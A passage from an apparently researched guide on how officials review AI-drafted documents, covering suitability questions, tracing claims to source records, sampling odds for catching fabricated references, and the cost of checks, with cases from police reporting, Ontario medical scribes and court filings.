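Stanley thinks that organisations that simply tell people to be careful are repeating a mistake engineers have made before. During the Second World War, the United States lost over 400 B-17 bombers in nearly identical crash landings, and the pilots got the blame. A psychologist then found that the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps looked the same and sat close together. Giving the two levers differently shaped handles almost eliminated the problem. Stanley wants policymakers to plan similarly for how people actually behave with AI, although for police reports he recommends not letting AI draft them.

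Researchers have also tried to redesign what the reader sees, with less dramatic results. In the most detailed attempt, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, which included the aquarium task, participants saw a long record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. They found it repetitive and tiring to review, and they missed small errors that changed the result.

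The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants also spent longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes a task against about six and a half with the others, which may account for some of its advantage.

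For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the agent's full record and to the websites the agent had used. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages and averages the paper reports.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
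|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

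The new interface helped people recognise errors faster, but they accepted just as many wrong answers as before. Their accuracy improved slightly, only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They were also more confident, especially when they accepted a wrong answer.

The paper expresses these differences as Hedges' g, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be a substantial improvement or a decline. The reduction in the time taken to recognize errors (−0.65) is also uncertain, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12. The rise in confidence when people accepted a wrong answer was large, at 0.85, but its interval starts at 0.01, barely above zero. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the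 two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

In the third study, checking became somewhat quicker, but people still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people will rely less on AI if checking becomes easier. The idea makes sense if time and effort are what stop people from checking, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which cumbersome displays led people to put less effort into verification. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of AI systems that write code, also recommends making correctness easy to challenge, and notes that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for judgement.

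One possible reason is that the interface both helped people check the answer and made it look as if it had already been checked. Its links took people to the websites, where they could compare the answer with outside evidence. Its green check marks appeared beside the requirements that the agent had apparently met, but they followed the agent's own record even when that record was wrong. The researchers suspect that the marks contributed to the misplaced confidence. In a licensing summary, a link to the right inspection report would make "three failed inspections" easier to verify, while a green check mark would only make the claim look verified. The study tested the links and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

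Changing the wording of the output may also help. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, so nobody used such a system. A summary with 12 claims would probably need a separate estimate for each, and a warning would only show the officer where to look.

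Axon has tried a blunter method in Draft One, its product for writing police reports, by inserting nonsense into drafts to force officers to review them. Stanley doubts that Draft One's safeguards do much good and says they often aren't in use. At best, catching the nonsense would show only that the officer had read the draft, because anyone can spot a nonsensical sentence without looking at the evidence.

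### When skipping a check is reasonable

Some checks aren't worth making. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. That seems reasonable, because the error left out only one recipe and affected only the participant who accepted it.

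This defence works when errors are rare and harmless, but a reader who never checks cannot know how rare they are. The harm is also hard to judge in advance, because other people may use the document for something else. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like an administrative convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The officer who accepted it without checking may have judged the risk correctly for a routine record, without knowing that the supervisor would rely on it.

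## Reviewing whether the work suits its purpose

People sometimes use a routine summary for a decision that its author never expected, so a suitability review has to start with the document's purpose. Before opening the draft, the officer should know who asked for it, what decision it will support and what a document of that kind must contain. The officer can then work through seven questions in order, starting with those that could rule out the whole document, because there is no need to correct the tone of a document that answers the wrong question.

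The table applies the questions to the licensing summary, on the assumption that the page includes the owner's reply, which promises repairs and doesn't dispute the inspections.

| Question | Example of a failure | What the officer finds on the licensing page |
|---|---|---|
| Should an AI system have drafted this kind of document? | The document must record something the system had no access to | The system had the whole file to condense |
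| Does it answer the question asked? | It recounts the history of the business but never addresses suspension | It recommends suspension |
| Does it cover the required matters? | It has no section on the owner's reply | Inspections, threshold, period, warning and reply all appear |
| Does it suit its audience? | It uses inspectors' codes that the decision-maker doesn't know | One page in plain language |
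| Does it separate fact from inference? | "The owner ignores hygiene rules" appears in the list of inspection results | The results come first, and a separate paragraph assesses the owner's attitude |
| Does it state uncertainty? | The owner denies receiving the warning, but the page treats delivery as settled | It notes that nobody has confirmed the repairs |
| Does the recommendation follow from the stated facts? | It lists two failures and a threshold of three, then recommends suspension | Three failures meet the threshold of three |

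### When an AI system should not write the document

Some documents exist to record what a particular person saw, heard and thought. For example, a law enforcement officer who uses force has to write a report explaining why. US Department of Homeland Security policy requires force to be reasonable in light of the facts and circumstances confronting the officer at the time, so anyone judging the report needs to know what that officer perceived.

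*Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, concerned immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists around Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis cited body-camera footage in which an agent asked ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. She wrote that if agents were relying on ChatGPT for reports on their use of force, they were even less believable, and that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when set against the footage.

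The case is poor evidence that ChatGPT put errors into official reports. Ellis's footnote describes "at least one instance" and doesn't name the agent's agency or identify the document as a use-of-force report. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, went further and wrote of agents using AI for use-of-force reports. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the order that Ellis's opinion supported. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026), the judges questioned her blanket finding that the government's witnesses were not credible, and warned against adopting her findings in future cases without more detailed analysis.

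The request was still a bad use of AI. A model given one sentence and a few pictures has no information about what the agent heard, feared or considered doing instead, so any such details in its narrative are made up. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that a request like this amounts to "begging it to make up facts".

Giving the system the full recording would help only up to a point. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested AI systems on 27 public recordings from UK police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. The system that did best on most measures had both the video and the audio, but the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The recordings came mostly from news outlets and over-represent severe incidents, so the error rates could differ for routine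 footage. Even a perfect description of a recording would leave out the officer's reasons and anything the camera missed.

An officer who was at the scene can correct the AI's draft from memory, but reading the draft may also affect that memory. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* raises this concern about drafts made directly from body-camera recordings, because officers have no chance to record their own account before seeing the AI's version. It would be safer for the officer to write or dictate an account first and then have the AI system organize it. Anyone could then compare the finished report with what the officer originally said.

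An organisation can also decide in advance which kinds of document AI may draft. In September 2024, the prosecutors' office in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept report narratives written with AI assistance. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, the office wanted cases to hold up in court and was worried about unintended errors. The Seattle Police Department (2025) later noted the prosecutors' position on Axon's Draft One and said it had no plans to use AI to write reports. The Federation of American Scientists memo is less strict. It suggests that police forces adopting the technology start with reports where errors matter less, such as those on traffic incidents.

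A police force can reasonably allow AI for one task and refuse it for another. Mustafa and Husain also describe KnifeHunter, a system that compares a photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue and ranks the likely matches. The correct answer is objective, and a person confirms every match. A narrative of a violent encounter has no such objective answer, and nobody checks it unless the force requires it. If the force decides by type of document, officers also avoid having to reject a draft that already looks finished, which few people with other cases waiting will want to do.

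### Reading the draft

If AI was a reasonable choice, the officer reads the draft against the remaining six questions. Before starting, the officer should have a list of required matters, taken from the governing rule or an established template. Someone who begins with the draft can easily judge it by its own headings. For example, a draft with tidy sections on inspections, warnings and history may seem complete to a reader who has forgotten that the owner had a right to reply.

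The audience includes everyone who will receive the document, and some of them may not be entitled to see all of it, as with the sensitive intelligence in the West Midlands report.

The officer can check whether each important sentence reports something observed or something concluded. For example, "The business failed an inspection in March" reports an event, while "The owner is unlikely to improve" is a conclusion, and the page should give the facts behind it. The wording doesn't always show the difference, as with the 5,000 Dutch officers in the West Midlands report, so the officer should ask where an unexplained figure came from.

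Uncertainty should appear in the summary wherever the page gives a reason for it. If the owner disputes a date, the summary shouldn't state one version as settled. The officer should also be wary of general warnings, such as a note at the bottom that some details may be inaccurate, because the decision-maker can't tell from them which details to doubt.

A useful way to check the recommendation is to cover it up and work out what should follow from the stated facts and the rule. This can expose a missing step. If the rule says that the authority *may* suspend a licence after three failures, three failures make suspension possible but don't explain why it is better than a warning. The summary needs to give the officer a reason for choosing suspension.

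### Three possible outcomes

The officer can accept the document for verification, return it for revision, or reject the use of AI for the task.

Acceptance means that the document is worth checking, but nobody may use it yet. The officer's note should make that clear, for example with the words "suitable, facts not yet checked". If the note says only "reviewed", the next person may assume that somebody has already checked the facts.

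The officer should return a document when a better draft could fix its defects, such as a missing section, unexplained jargon or an unsupported conclusion. The instructions should be specific and point to the evidence for anything missing. If an officer tells an AI system to add the owner's reply and the system doesn't have it, the system may make up a convincing one. Models can also change sentences that nobody asked them to change, so the officer should reread the whole revised page. Any facts verified in the old version should be checked again if their wording has changed.

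Rejecting the use of AI is right when a better draft wouldn't solve the problem. This applies when the document has to record a person's own perceptions, and may apply when the organisation has no evidence to check the draft against. A person should then write the document from the evidence or from memory, without starting from the AI draft. Reviewers should also consider rejecting the use of AI when they keep returning drafts for the same defect. For example, if AI summaries repeatedly present inspectors' suspicions as findings, the office should question whether AI suits the task, not just correct each summary.

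King County's prosecutors rejected all police reports written with AI, even though some looked good. GeekWire quotes an example from their memo, "an otherwise excellent report" that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. A reviewer checking whether that report suited its purpose might well have passed it.

### What reading alone can and cannot reveal

The licensing summary passes all seven questions, and the officer would be right to accept it for verification. The review does not catch the false count of three failures, because that count is consistent with everything else on the page. The officer would have caught it if one paragraph had given three failures and another had listed only two dates.

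A careful reader can spot contradictions of that kind, missing headings, and conclusions that the stated facts don't support. A reader can also catch nonsense, as police in Heber City, Utah, found when an AI program's report claimed that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls such an error harmless because it is easy to detect, but points out that a different film might have caused a far more dangerous one. Dialogue from a crime drama, for instance, could put a threat into a report about a domestic dispute, where it would not look strange.

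A plausible false fact gives the reader no such signal. In a 2025 research project at Carnegie Mellon University, organised by the memo's author, an AI system received information that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, with no reason given. The finished report stated that the victim had refused transport. That statement is ordinary in a police report, and it could lead a reader to think the victim was uncooperative or not badly hurt.

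Small additions can matter a great deal later. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) point out that content added to a witness statement could make a weak case look strong enough for a criminal charge. It could also damage a strong case if the defence discovers the addition and uses it to cast doubt on a reliable witness. They worked out these scenarios for the legal system of England and Wales, and the scenarios don't show how often either happens.

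A reviewer also can't detect omitted evidence from the summary alone. People can confuse this with a missing section, which an officer with a list of required matters will notice. But if the summary has a section on the landlord's reply that leaves out a letter accepting responsibility for the blocked drains, it will look complete, and only someone who opens the file will find the letter.

In a university exercise, the Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained false statements, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers, who had no specific training in editing AI-generated text, missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The memo doesn't give the share of errors they missed or describe the evidence they could consult, so the exercise doesn't show how often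 working officers would miss such errors. But it suggests that job experience alone isn't enough for officers to notice the errors.

### What subject knowledge adds

Subject knowledge makes a suitability review much better. It lets an officer see that a required matter is missing, that the page cites the wrong threshold, or that a recommendation is one the authority never makes. A newcomer could miss all of these. Experience also helps with checking facts, because an expert can recognise an impossible or very unusual claim and look it up.

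Knowing what usually happens doesn't tell an expert whether a document is right about what happened this time. This matters particularly with AI, because the false details a model produces tend to be typical. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes them as roughly consistent with the model's training data but incorrect in the current circumstances. For example, a model might falsely write that a victim refused transport or that a suspect held a knife, both of which do sometimes happen. An expert can often notice an odd detail, but may be no better than anyone else at doubting a typical one.

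Lawyers have the same difficulty with legal research. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described AI tools that produce plausible text and cite cases that don't support it. A tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that allows the defence under certain conditions. Someone who knew this area of law well might doubt the answer, but the defender found such errors by reading the cited case.

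The licensing officer's experience has the same limit. If inspectors in the area normally visit once a year, an officer who sees three failures in four months may wonder why and open the file. But if the dates look normal, the officer's experience gives no reason to doubt the count, because some businesses do fail three inspections.

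## Checking consequential claims against source evidence

The officer has accepted the licensing summary for verification and now has to compare its claims with the records in the file. The method is the same for a medical note or a legal brief, though the records are different.

### The steps

1. Split the text into single claims. "The business failed three inspections in two years and ignored a written warning" contains at least four: how many inspections the business failed, over what period, whether the owner received a warning and whether the owner ignored it.
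2. Mark the claims that would change the decision or cause harm if they were wrong, and write them down.
3. Find the original record for each marked claim. For an inspection, that is the inspector's report, not a later letter that mentions it.
4. Read the record and decide whether it supports the claim, supports only part of it, contradicts it or is silent.
5. Search the source for important facts that the text leaves out.
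6. Record each claim, the place in the source and the result, along with the version of the document.

Writing the claims down before opening the file stops them from changing during the check. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose a method for checking AI-produced research and recommend freezing the list for this reason. Without a list, an officer may start by asking whether the business failed three inspections and finish by confirming only that inspectors visited three times, which is true and easier to see from the file.

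Some claims have more than one meaning. For example, an inspection scheme may allow a pass on condition of repairs, which could be reported in a summary as either a pass or a failure. When a claim could be true in one sense and false in another, Eigner and colleagues check the two senses separately. The licensing officer would also need to look up what counts as a failure under the rule.

A record that doesn't address a claim is easy to mistake for one that supports it, because nothing in the record conflicts with the claim. The officer should look for another record that does address it. If there isn't one, the officer should remove the claim or tell the decision-maker that nobody has confirmed it.

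### The licensing file

The summary has 12 factual claims, and the officer marks the four on which the suspension depends.

| Claim | Where the officer looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The business failed three inspections | The three inspection reports, pages 5 to 16 | Contradicted: two failures and one pass |
| Three failures are the threshold for suspension | The current licensing rule, which is not in the file | Supported |
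| All the inspections fell within the period the rule counts | The dates on the reports, compared with the rule | Supported |
| The owner received a written warning | The warning letter on page 18 and the owner's reply on page 21 | Supported by the two together |

Suppose the report on the passed inspection lists one item out of 20, a cracked tile, as "failed". The word then appears in all three reports, which could be how the AI system counted three. An officer who searched the file for "failed" would also count three. The officer has to read the overall result on the last page of each report.

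The warning letter by itself proves only that the office wrote a warning, not that the owner received it. The owner's reply quotes the letter's date, so the letter must have arrived.

The officer looks for omissions by working in the other direction, from the file to the summary. For each document listed in the file, the officer checks whether a decision-maker would want to know about it and whether the summary mentions it. Page 27 is a plumber's invoice dated a week after the last failed inspection. The summary's statement that nobody has confirmed the repairs is still true, but someone considering a suspension would want to know that a plumber had billed for the work.

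The officer returns the page so that the count and the recommendation can change and the invoice can go in.

### Fabrication, inaccuracy and omission in medical notes

Tests in Ontario found similar errors in AI scribes that doctors can buy, which record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews the professionals' comments on the 20 vendors that the agency later approved.

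| Type of error | Example | Approved vendors whose notes contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "No masses found", though nobody in the recordings had discussed this | 9 of 20 |
| Inaccuracy | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Omission | Key details about the patient's mental health | 17 of 20 in at least one test, 6 of 20 in both |

Every approved vendor's notes contained at least one of these types of error. A doctor could catch the wrong drug by comparing the note with the prescription. "No masses found" is harder to catch because it is an ordinary statement in a medical note and nothing in the recording contradicts it. Omissions were the most widespread error, and a doctor who checked only the statements in the note would have missed them.

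These results can't be used to estimate the chance that a given sentence is wrong, because they count vendors, not sentences, and come from only two recordings. Critics have also pointed to flaws in the audit, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). But the tests may have made the products look better than they are, because vendors produced their notes offline. The Auditor General of Ontario warns that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes, although they had to sign a statement that they had not edited them.

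Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's possible score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and had no minimum mark. A vendor could therefore have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval, so doctors could not take the province's approval as evidence of accuracy. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but they did not have to confirm in the system that they had done so.

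Shelley Spence, the auditor general, asked her own doctor to look at the AI scribe's transcript after an appointment because her voice did not sound normal. Checking the transcript would catch an obvious mishearing. But the system also produced the transcript, so a drug name it misheard could be wrong in both the transcript and the note. To catch that error, the doctor would have to rely on memory, the prescription or the recording.

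### A real citation may not support its sentence

Many AI systems now attach a source to each statement, which makes the source quicker to find, but the reader still has to open it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example from depositions, the transcripts of testimony that witnesses give under oath before a trial. A summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million and cited a passage. The passage was real and supported the amount, but it did not specify life insurance.

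A checker should compare every part of the claim that matters with the source, including who or what the claim describes, the date and any conditions. Someone who looks only for a matching number may find it and miss an error elsewhere in the claim. For instance, an inspection report may be about the right company but a different restaurant, or a cited rule may have changed since the inspection.

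Farzi and colleagues' prototype rated the citation as accurate and as covering the claim, but as insufficient support for it. A hurried reader who saw two good ratings and one bad one might well have kept the sentence.

A precise citation can also be false. In Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center, the plaintiff filed a 40-page declaration containing what looked like word-for-word quotations from depositions, with page and line numbers. According to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the other side's lawyers checked the transcripts and found that the quotations did not exist. eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations* (2026) quotes the court's view that someone had apparently used AI "not to hallucinate the law, but to hallucinate the facts". The page and line numbers made the declaration look well researched, but the other side could easily disprove it by looking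 them up.

### Evidence that only looks independent

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is unreliable. In the Nova Scotia case Arbuckle v Tanner, a man appealing a family court ruling filed an AI-generated transcript under a real court reporter's name. He referred to the transcript 24 times in his written argument, according to Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026). Anyone who checked the argument against that transcript might have found that the two agreed.

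The lawyer for the child's mother first noticed that the transcript was incomplete. When the father filed a fuller version, she compared it with one she had ordered from a different transcription service and found 39 discrepancies. The father's version contained testimony the witness had not given and left out entire exchanges between the lawyers and the judge.

The father argued that the testimony he relied on was still materially consistent with the audio recording. Counting the discrepancies can't show whether he was right, because some could be trivial, although the mother's lawyer called them material. The court dismissed his appeal for several reasons, including his false certificate, and found the case "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct" (quoted in Mach, 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*).

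Machine transcripts can also be poor evidence without any intent to deceive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026) reproduces an order from a Virginia court that makes automatic transcripts of its proceedings. The judge reviewed the transcript of this trial, found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies", and refused to release it, partly because readers might misunderstand what had happened in court.

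Such a transcript can still help someone find the right part of a recording. eDiscovery Today (2026) describes a criminal case in which the government supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview. Judge Berg noted that no court reporter had verified it, and that its purpose was to make the audio easier to follow. When a claim depends on exact words, the checker should listen to the recording, since one misheard word can change whether a suspect seems to have asked for a lawyer.

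Asking another AI system to summarise the same file doesn't provide independent evidence either. If both systems mistake the cracked tile for a failed inspection, both will report three failures. Eigner and colleagues make this point about groups of AI models that check one another, and note that even independently written programs are known to fail in similar ways. Disagreement between two summaries is more useful, because it shows that at least one is wrong and which part of the file to check.

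In Matter of Weber, a 2024 New York case, an expert witness used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. Mondaq's *Virtual Termination Meetings And AI* reports that the court entered a similar prompt three times and got three different results. The expert couldn't remember his prompt or name Copilot's sources. A newer system might give the same answer every time, but that wouldn't show that the answer was correct.

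Better evidence comes from an independent source, such as a recording of the event, a second inspector's notes or the owner's copy of a letter.

### Which claims are worth checking

Few offices can afford to trace every claim this carefully. A simple rule is to check a claim when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check will find the error, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the cost of checking. Multiplying the first three gives the loss that the check prevents on average.

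Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong and a check finds 90% of errors. Each check takes ten minutes and costs £5, at £30 an hour. If a wrong number of failed inspections would lead to a wrongful suspension that costs the owner £8,000, checking that number prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × £8,000 = £360, which is 72 times the cost of the check. If a wrong number of tables would cost £20 to put right, checking it prevents an average loss of only £0.90, so it isn't worth £5.

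With these figures, a check pays for itself when the possible loss is more than about £111. The officer's estimates don't have to be very accurate when the possible loss is well above that. For the £8,000 claim, the check is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below 1 in 1,440.

The result depends much more on whose losses the office counts. If it ignored the owner's £8,000 and counted only £100 of staff time for dealing with a complaint, the check would prevent an average loss of £4.50 and would no longer seem worth £5. So L has to include losses to people outside the organisation. Some of these, such as wrongly losing custody of a child, have no sensible price, but it is usually obvious that they justify a ten-minute check.

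The chance of error also varies between claims. ASIS International summarises a European Broadcasting Union study of AI assistants answering questions about the news. The assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines involving several people, detailed information, and topics that required attributing claims correctly or separating fact from opinion. They had fewer significant problems with simple facts, such as where Elon Musk was born. If case summaries follow the same pattern, a count of failures across several dated reports should have a higher p than the business's address.

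Some checks cost money as well as time. The Virginia court preferred certified transcripts, which would probably cost at least hundreds of dollars, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. If a transcript cost $300, and p and d stayed the same, it would be worth ordering when the possible loss exceeded about $6,700. Sometimes the same records cover several claims. The three inspection reports contain both the results and the dates, so once the officer has opened them to check the count, checking the dates takes almost no extra time.

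### What a random sample can and cannot find

The rule leaves many minor errors uncorrected. If the licensing office produces 200 summaries a month, each with eight minor claims, and 5% of those claims are wrong, it will send out 80 errors a month. Relins and Birks warn that many uses of AI that seem low-risk may together affect an organisation more than a single high-risk use, because their output enters its records and later decisions. Checking a random sample of the minor claims would show whether the error rate is about 5% and whether the errors are as harmless as the office assumes.

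A sample is much less useful for deciding whether one particular document is free of errors. In autumn 2025, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with false references. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. The figure comes from Der Spiegel, and iAfrica attributes it to researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* gives the figure more cautiously, as one count, and adds that ENISA later issued a version with some links corrected. ENISA admitted the errors and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions".

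If the count is right, a reviewer who checked ten footnotes at random would probably have found nothing wrong. The chance that the first footnote is sound is 466 in 492, the chance that the next is also sound is 465 in 491, and so on. Multiplying ten of these fractions gives a 58% chance that all ten are sound.

The density of errors makes a big difference. EY Canada withdrew a report after GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text, examined its sources. According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 sources were fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. The table compares that report with ENISA's and with a hypothetical one with only two faulty footnotes.

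| Faulty references | Chance of finding at least one with 3 random checks | With 10 checks | With 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 27 (EY Canada) | 94% | Over 99% | Not applicable |
| 26 of 492 (ENISA) | 15% | 42% | 94% |
| 2 of 492 (hypothetical) | 1% | 4% | 19% |

Three checks of the EY report would have been as effective as fifty checks of ENISA's. But many documents are more like the hypothetical one. In a study by Topaz of biomedical papers with hallucinated references, the vast majority had only one or two (reported in Fortune, 2026). If one of a paper's 40 references is false, ten random checks would miss it three times out of four.

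These figures apply when the reviewer picks footnotes at random from the whole report. Checking only the first ten footnotes could be much less effective, for example if all the errors are in a later chapter that somebody else drafted.

ENISA also didn't need to sample its footnotes to find dead links. "All it would have taken was one click", said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers. At ten seconds a click, a person could have tried all 492 footnotes in 82 minutes, and a simple program could have tested the links much faster. Neither method would show whether a working page supports the sentence that cites it. A bad footnote doesn't prove that its sentence is false, but it does mean that readers can't use the footnote to check the sentence.

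For the licensing summary, checking a random sample of claims would be much worse than checking the consequential ones. Four claims picked at random from the 12 would include the false count only a third of the time.

### Does real verification mean doing the work again?

Relins and Birks think that human review of AI analysis is incoherent for many of the tasks that organisations want to give AI. They argue that to find an error, the reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the AI redundant, or work it out independently, which repeats the work that the AI was supposed to save. For these tasks, they argue, an organisation cannot have both the time savings and meaningful oversight.

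This is too strong for single factual claims, because confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone writing the licensing summary has to read 30 pages and decide what matters. The officer can disprove the claim of "three failed inspections" by reading only the last page of three reports, without knowing the right answer beforehand.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this difference solve–verify asymmetry, according to safeaipro's *AI human oversight*. The asymmetry can also be reversed, as when an AI system produces text in seconds that takes a person hours to check. Eigner and colleagues describe the ideal arrangement from mathematics, in which an unreliable system finds a proof and a small, trusted program checks it. A mistake in finding the proof may make the check fail, but it can't make a false statement pass. Few office documents can be checked that strictly, though checks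 of arithmetic and dates come close.

Links to the source make claims easier to check in long documents. The nine deposition transcripts that Farzi and colleagues used averaged about 3,760 lines each. With a page and line number, a lawyer can check a claim by reading the cited lines and enough around them to understand the context. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing summaries. It also increased their trust, which is less reassuring. People may edit faster because they find the evidence sooner or because they look at less of it, and the studies of checking interfaces described earlier give some reason to worry that they look at less.

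The objection is much more convincing for omissions. Nobody can be confident that a summary includes everything important without knowing what the source contains. The officer's list of documents works for a 30-page file with sensible titles, but it would be little help with a single transcript of several hundred pages. The prototype built by Farzi and colleagues extracts key facts from the transcript and lists those that the summary lacks. But an AI model extracts the facts, so one that it overlooks may be missing from both the summary and the list of omissions.

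Relins and Birks are also right about conclusions that depend on weighing many facts together. No single record can confirm that an owner is unlikely to improve, so a reviewer testing that conclusion has to consider the evidence and form a view. In the approach safeaipro describes, a doctor asks whether an AI's diagnosis makes sense and is consistent with what a responsible expert would do, without repeating the diagnostic work. This is a useful check of plausibility, but the mistaken licensing recommendation would pass it.

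Suppose an officer at the licensing office takes about an hour to read the file and another 30 minutes to write the summary by hand. If AI writes the summary and the officer spends eight minutes looking up the four consequential claims, the office saves 82 minutes. If the officer also reads the whole file to look for omissions, it saves 22. Full verification therefore removes most of the benefit here, though not all of it. A manager who has counted on saving 82 minutes can't also expect someone to have read the file.

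The office could require a full reading where the possible loss is large, as it is for suspensions, and use the document list for routine renewals. This carries some risk of omissions in the renewals, and the office should be open about accepting it. If a full reading would take longer than writing the summary from scratch, it makes more sense for a person to write it.

### AI tools that check claims

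If checking takes too long, the office can have another AI system do it. Such a system can split a document into claims, search the sources and rate the support for each claim far faster than a person could. An imperfect checker can still be useful, but the office needs to know how often it is wrong and whether it more often accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones.

Farzi and colleagues don't provide that information for their prototype, which they have not tested with users. The prototype uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to write summaries and another to evaluate them. Models from the same developer may share some weaknesses. If these two do, the evaluator would be most likely to miss the errors that the writer makes most often.

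A 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time. A lawyer might well use one of these tools to check a legal claim. But the study measured errors in the tools' answers, not how many false claims the tools would catch, and the products may have changed in the two years since.

In a 2026 case from mathematics, Rammal and colleagues used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning. Eigner and colleagues report that many of the statements were later found to be mistranslated. Lean can establish that a formal statement has been proved, but not that it means the same as the sentence in the textbook. Similarly, a tool that checks case summaries could correctly confirm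 that the file contains three inspection reports and then mark "three failed inspections" as supported without checking whether the inspections failed.

An office can measure a tool's error rates by running it on claims that people have already checked against the records. It needs to know both the share of false claims that the tool passes and the share of true claims that it flags. A single accuracy score can hide a failure to catch false claims. If 5% of claims are false, a tool that passes every claim is 95% accurate.

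Suppose a tool catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, it would produce the following results.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 |

About a third of the flags would be right, so a person would have to look at 140 claims to find 45 errors. Among the 860 claims that passed, the chance of error would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. This improvement would not justify skipping the important checks. With the earlier figures, a £5 check by a person would be worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeded about £960. The £8,000 claim is still far above that, and checking it would prevent an average loss of about £42.

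A tool like this could therefore save people from checking many claims of moderate importance, but they would still need to check the claims on which a suspension depends. Even this assumes that the tool catches 90% of the drafting system's errors. If the office measured that rate on mistakes made by people, the tool could catch far fewer of the mistakes made by an AI model similar to itself.

To find out quickly whether a check uses the detail that matters, Eigner and colleagues also suggest changing one item in the claim and running the check again. If the officer changes "three failed inspections" to "four" and the tool still reports that the file supports the claim, it isn't checking the number.

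## Approving a use or an action

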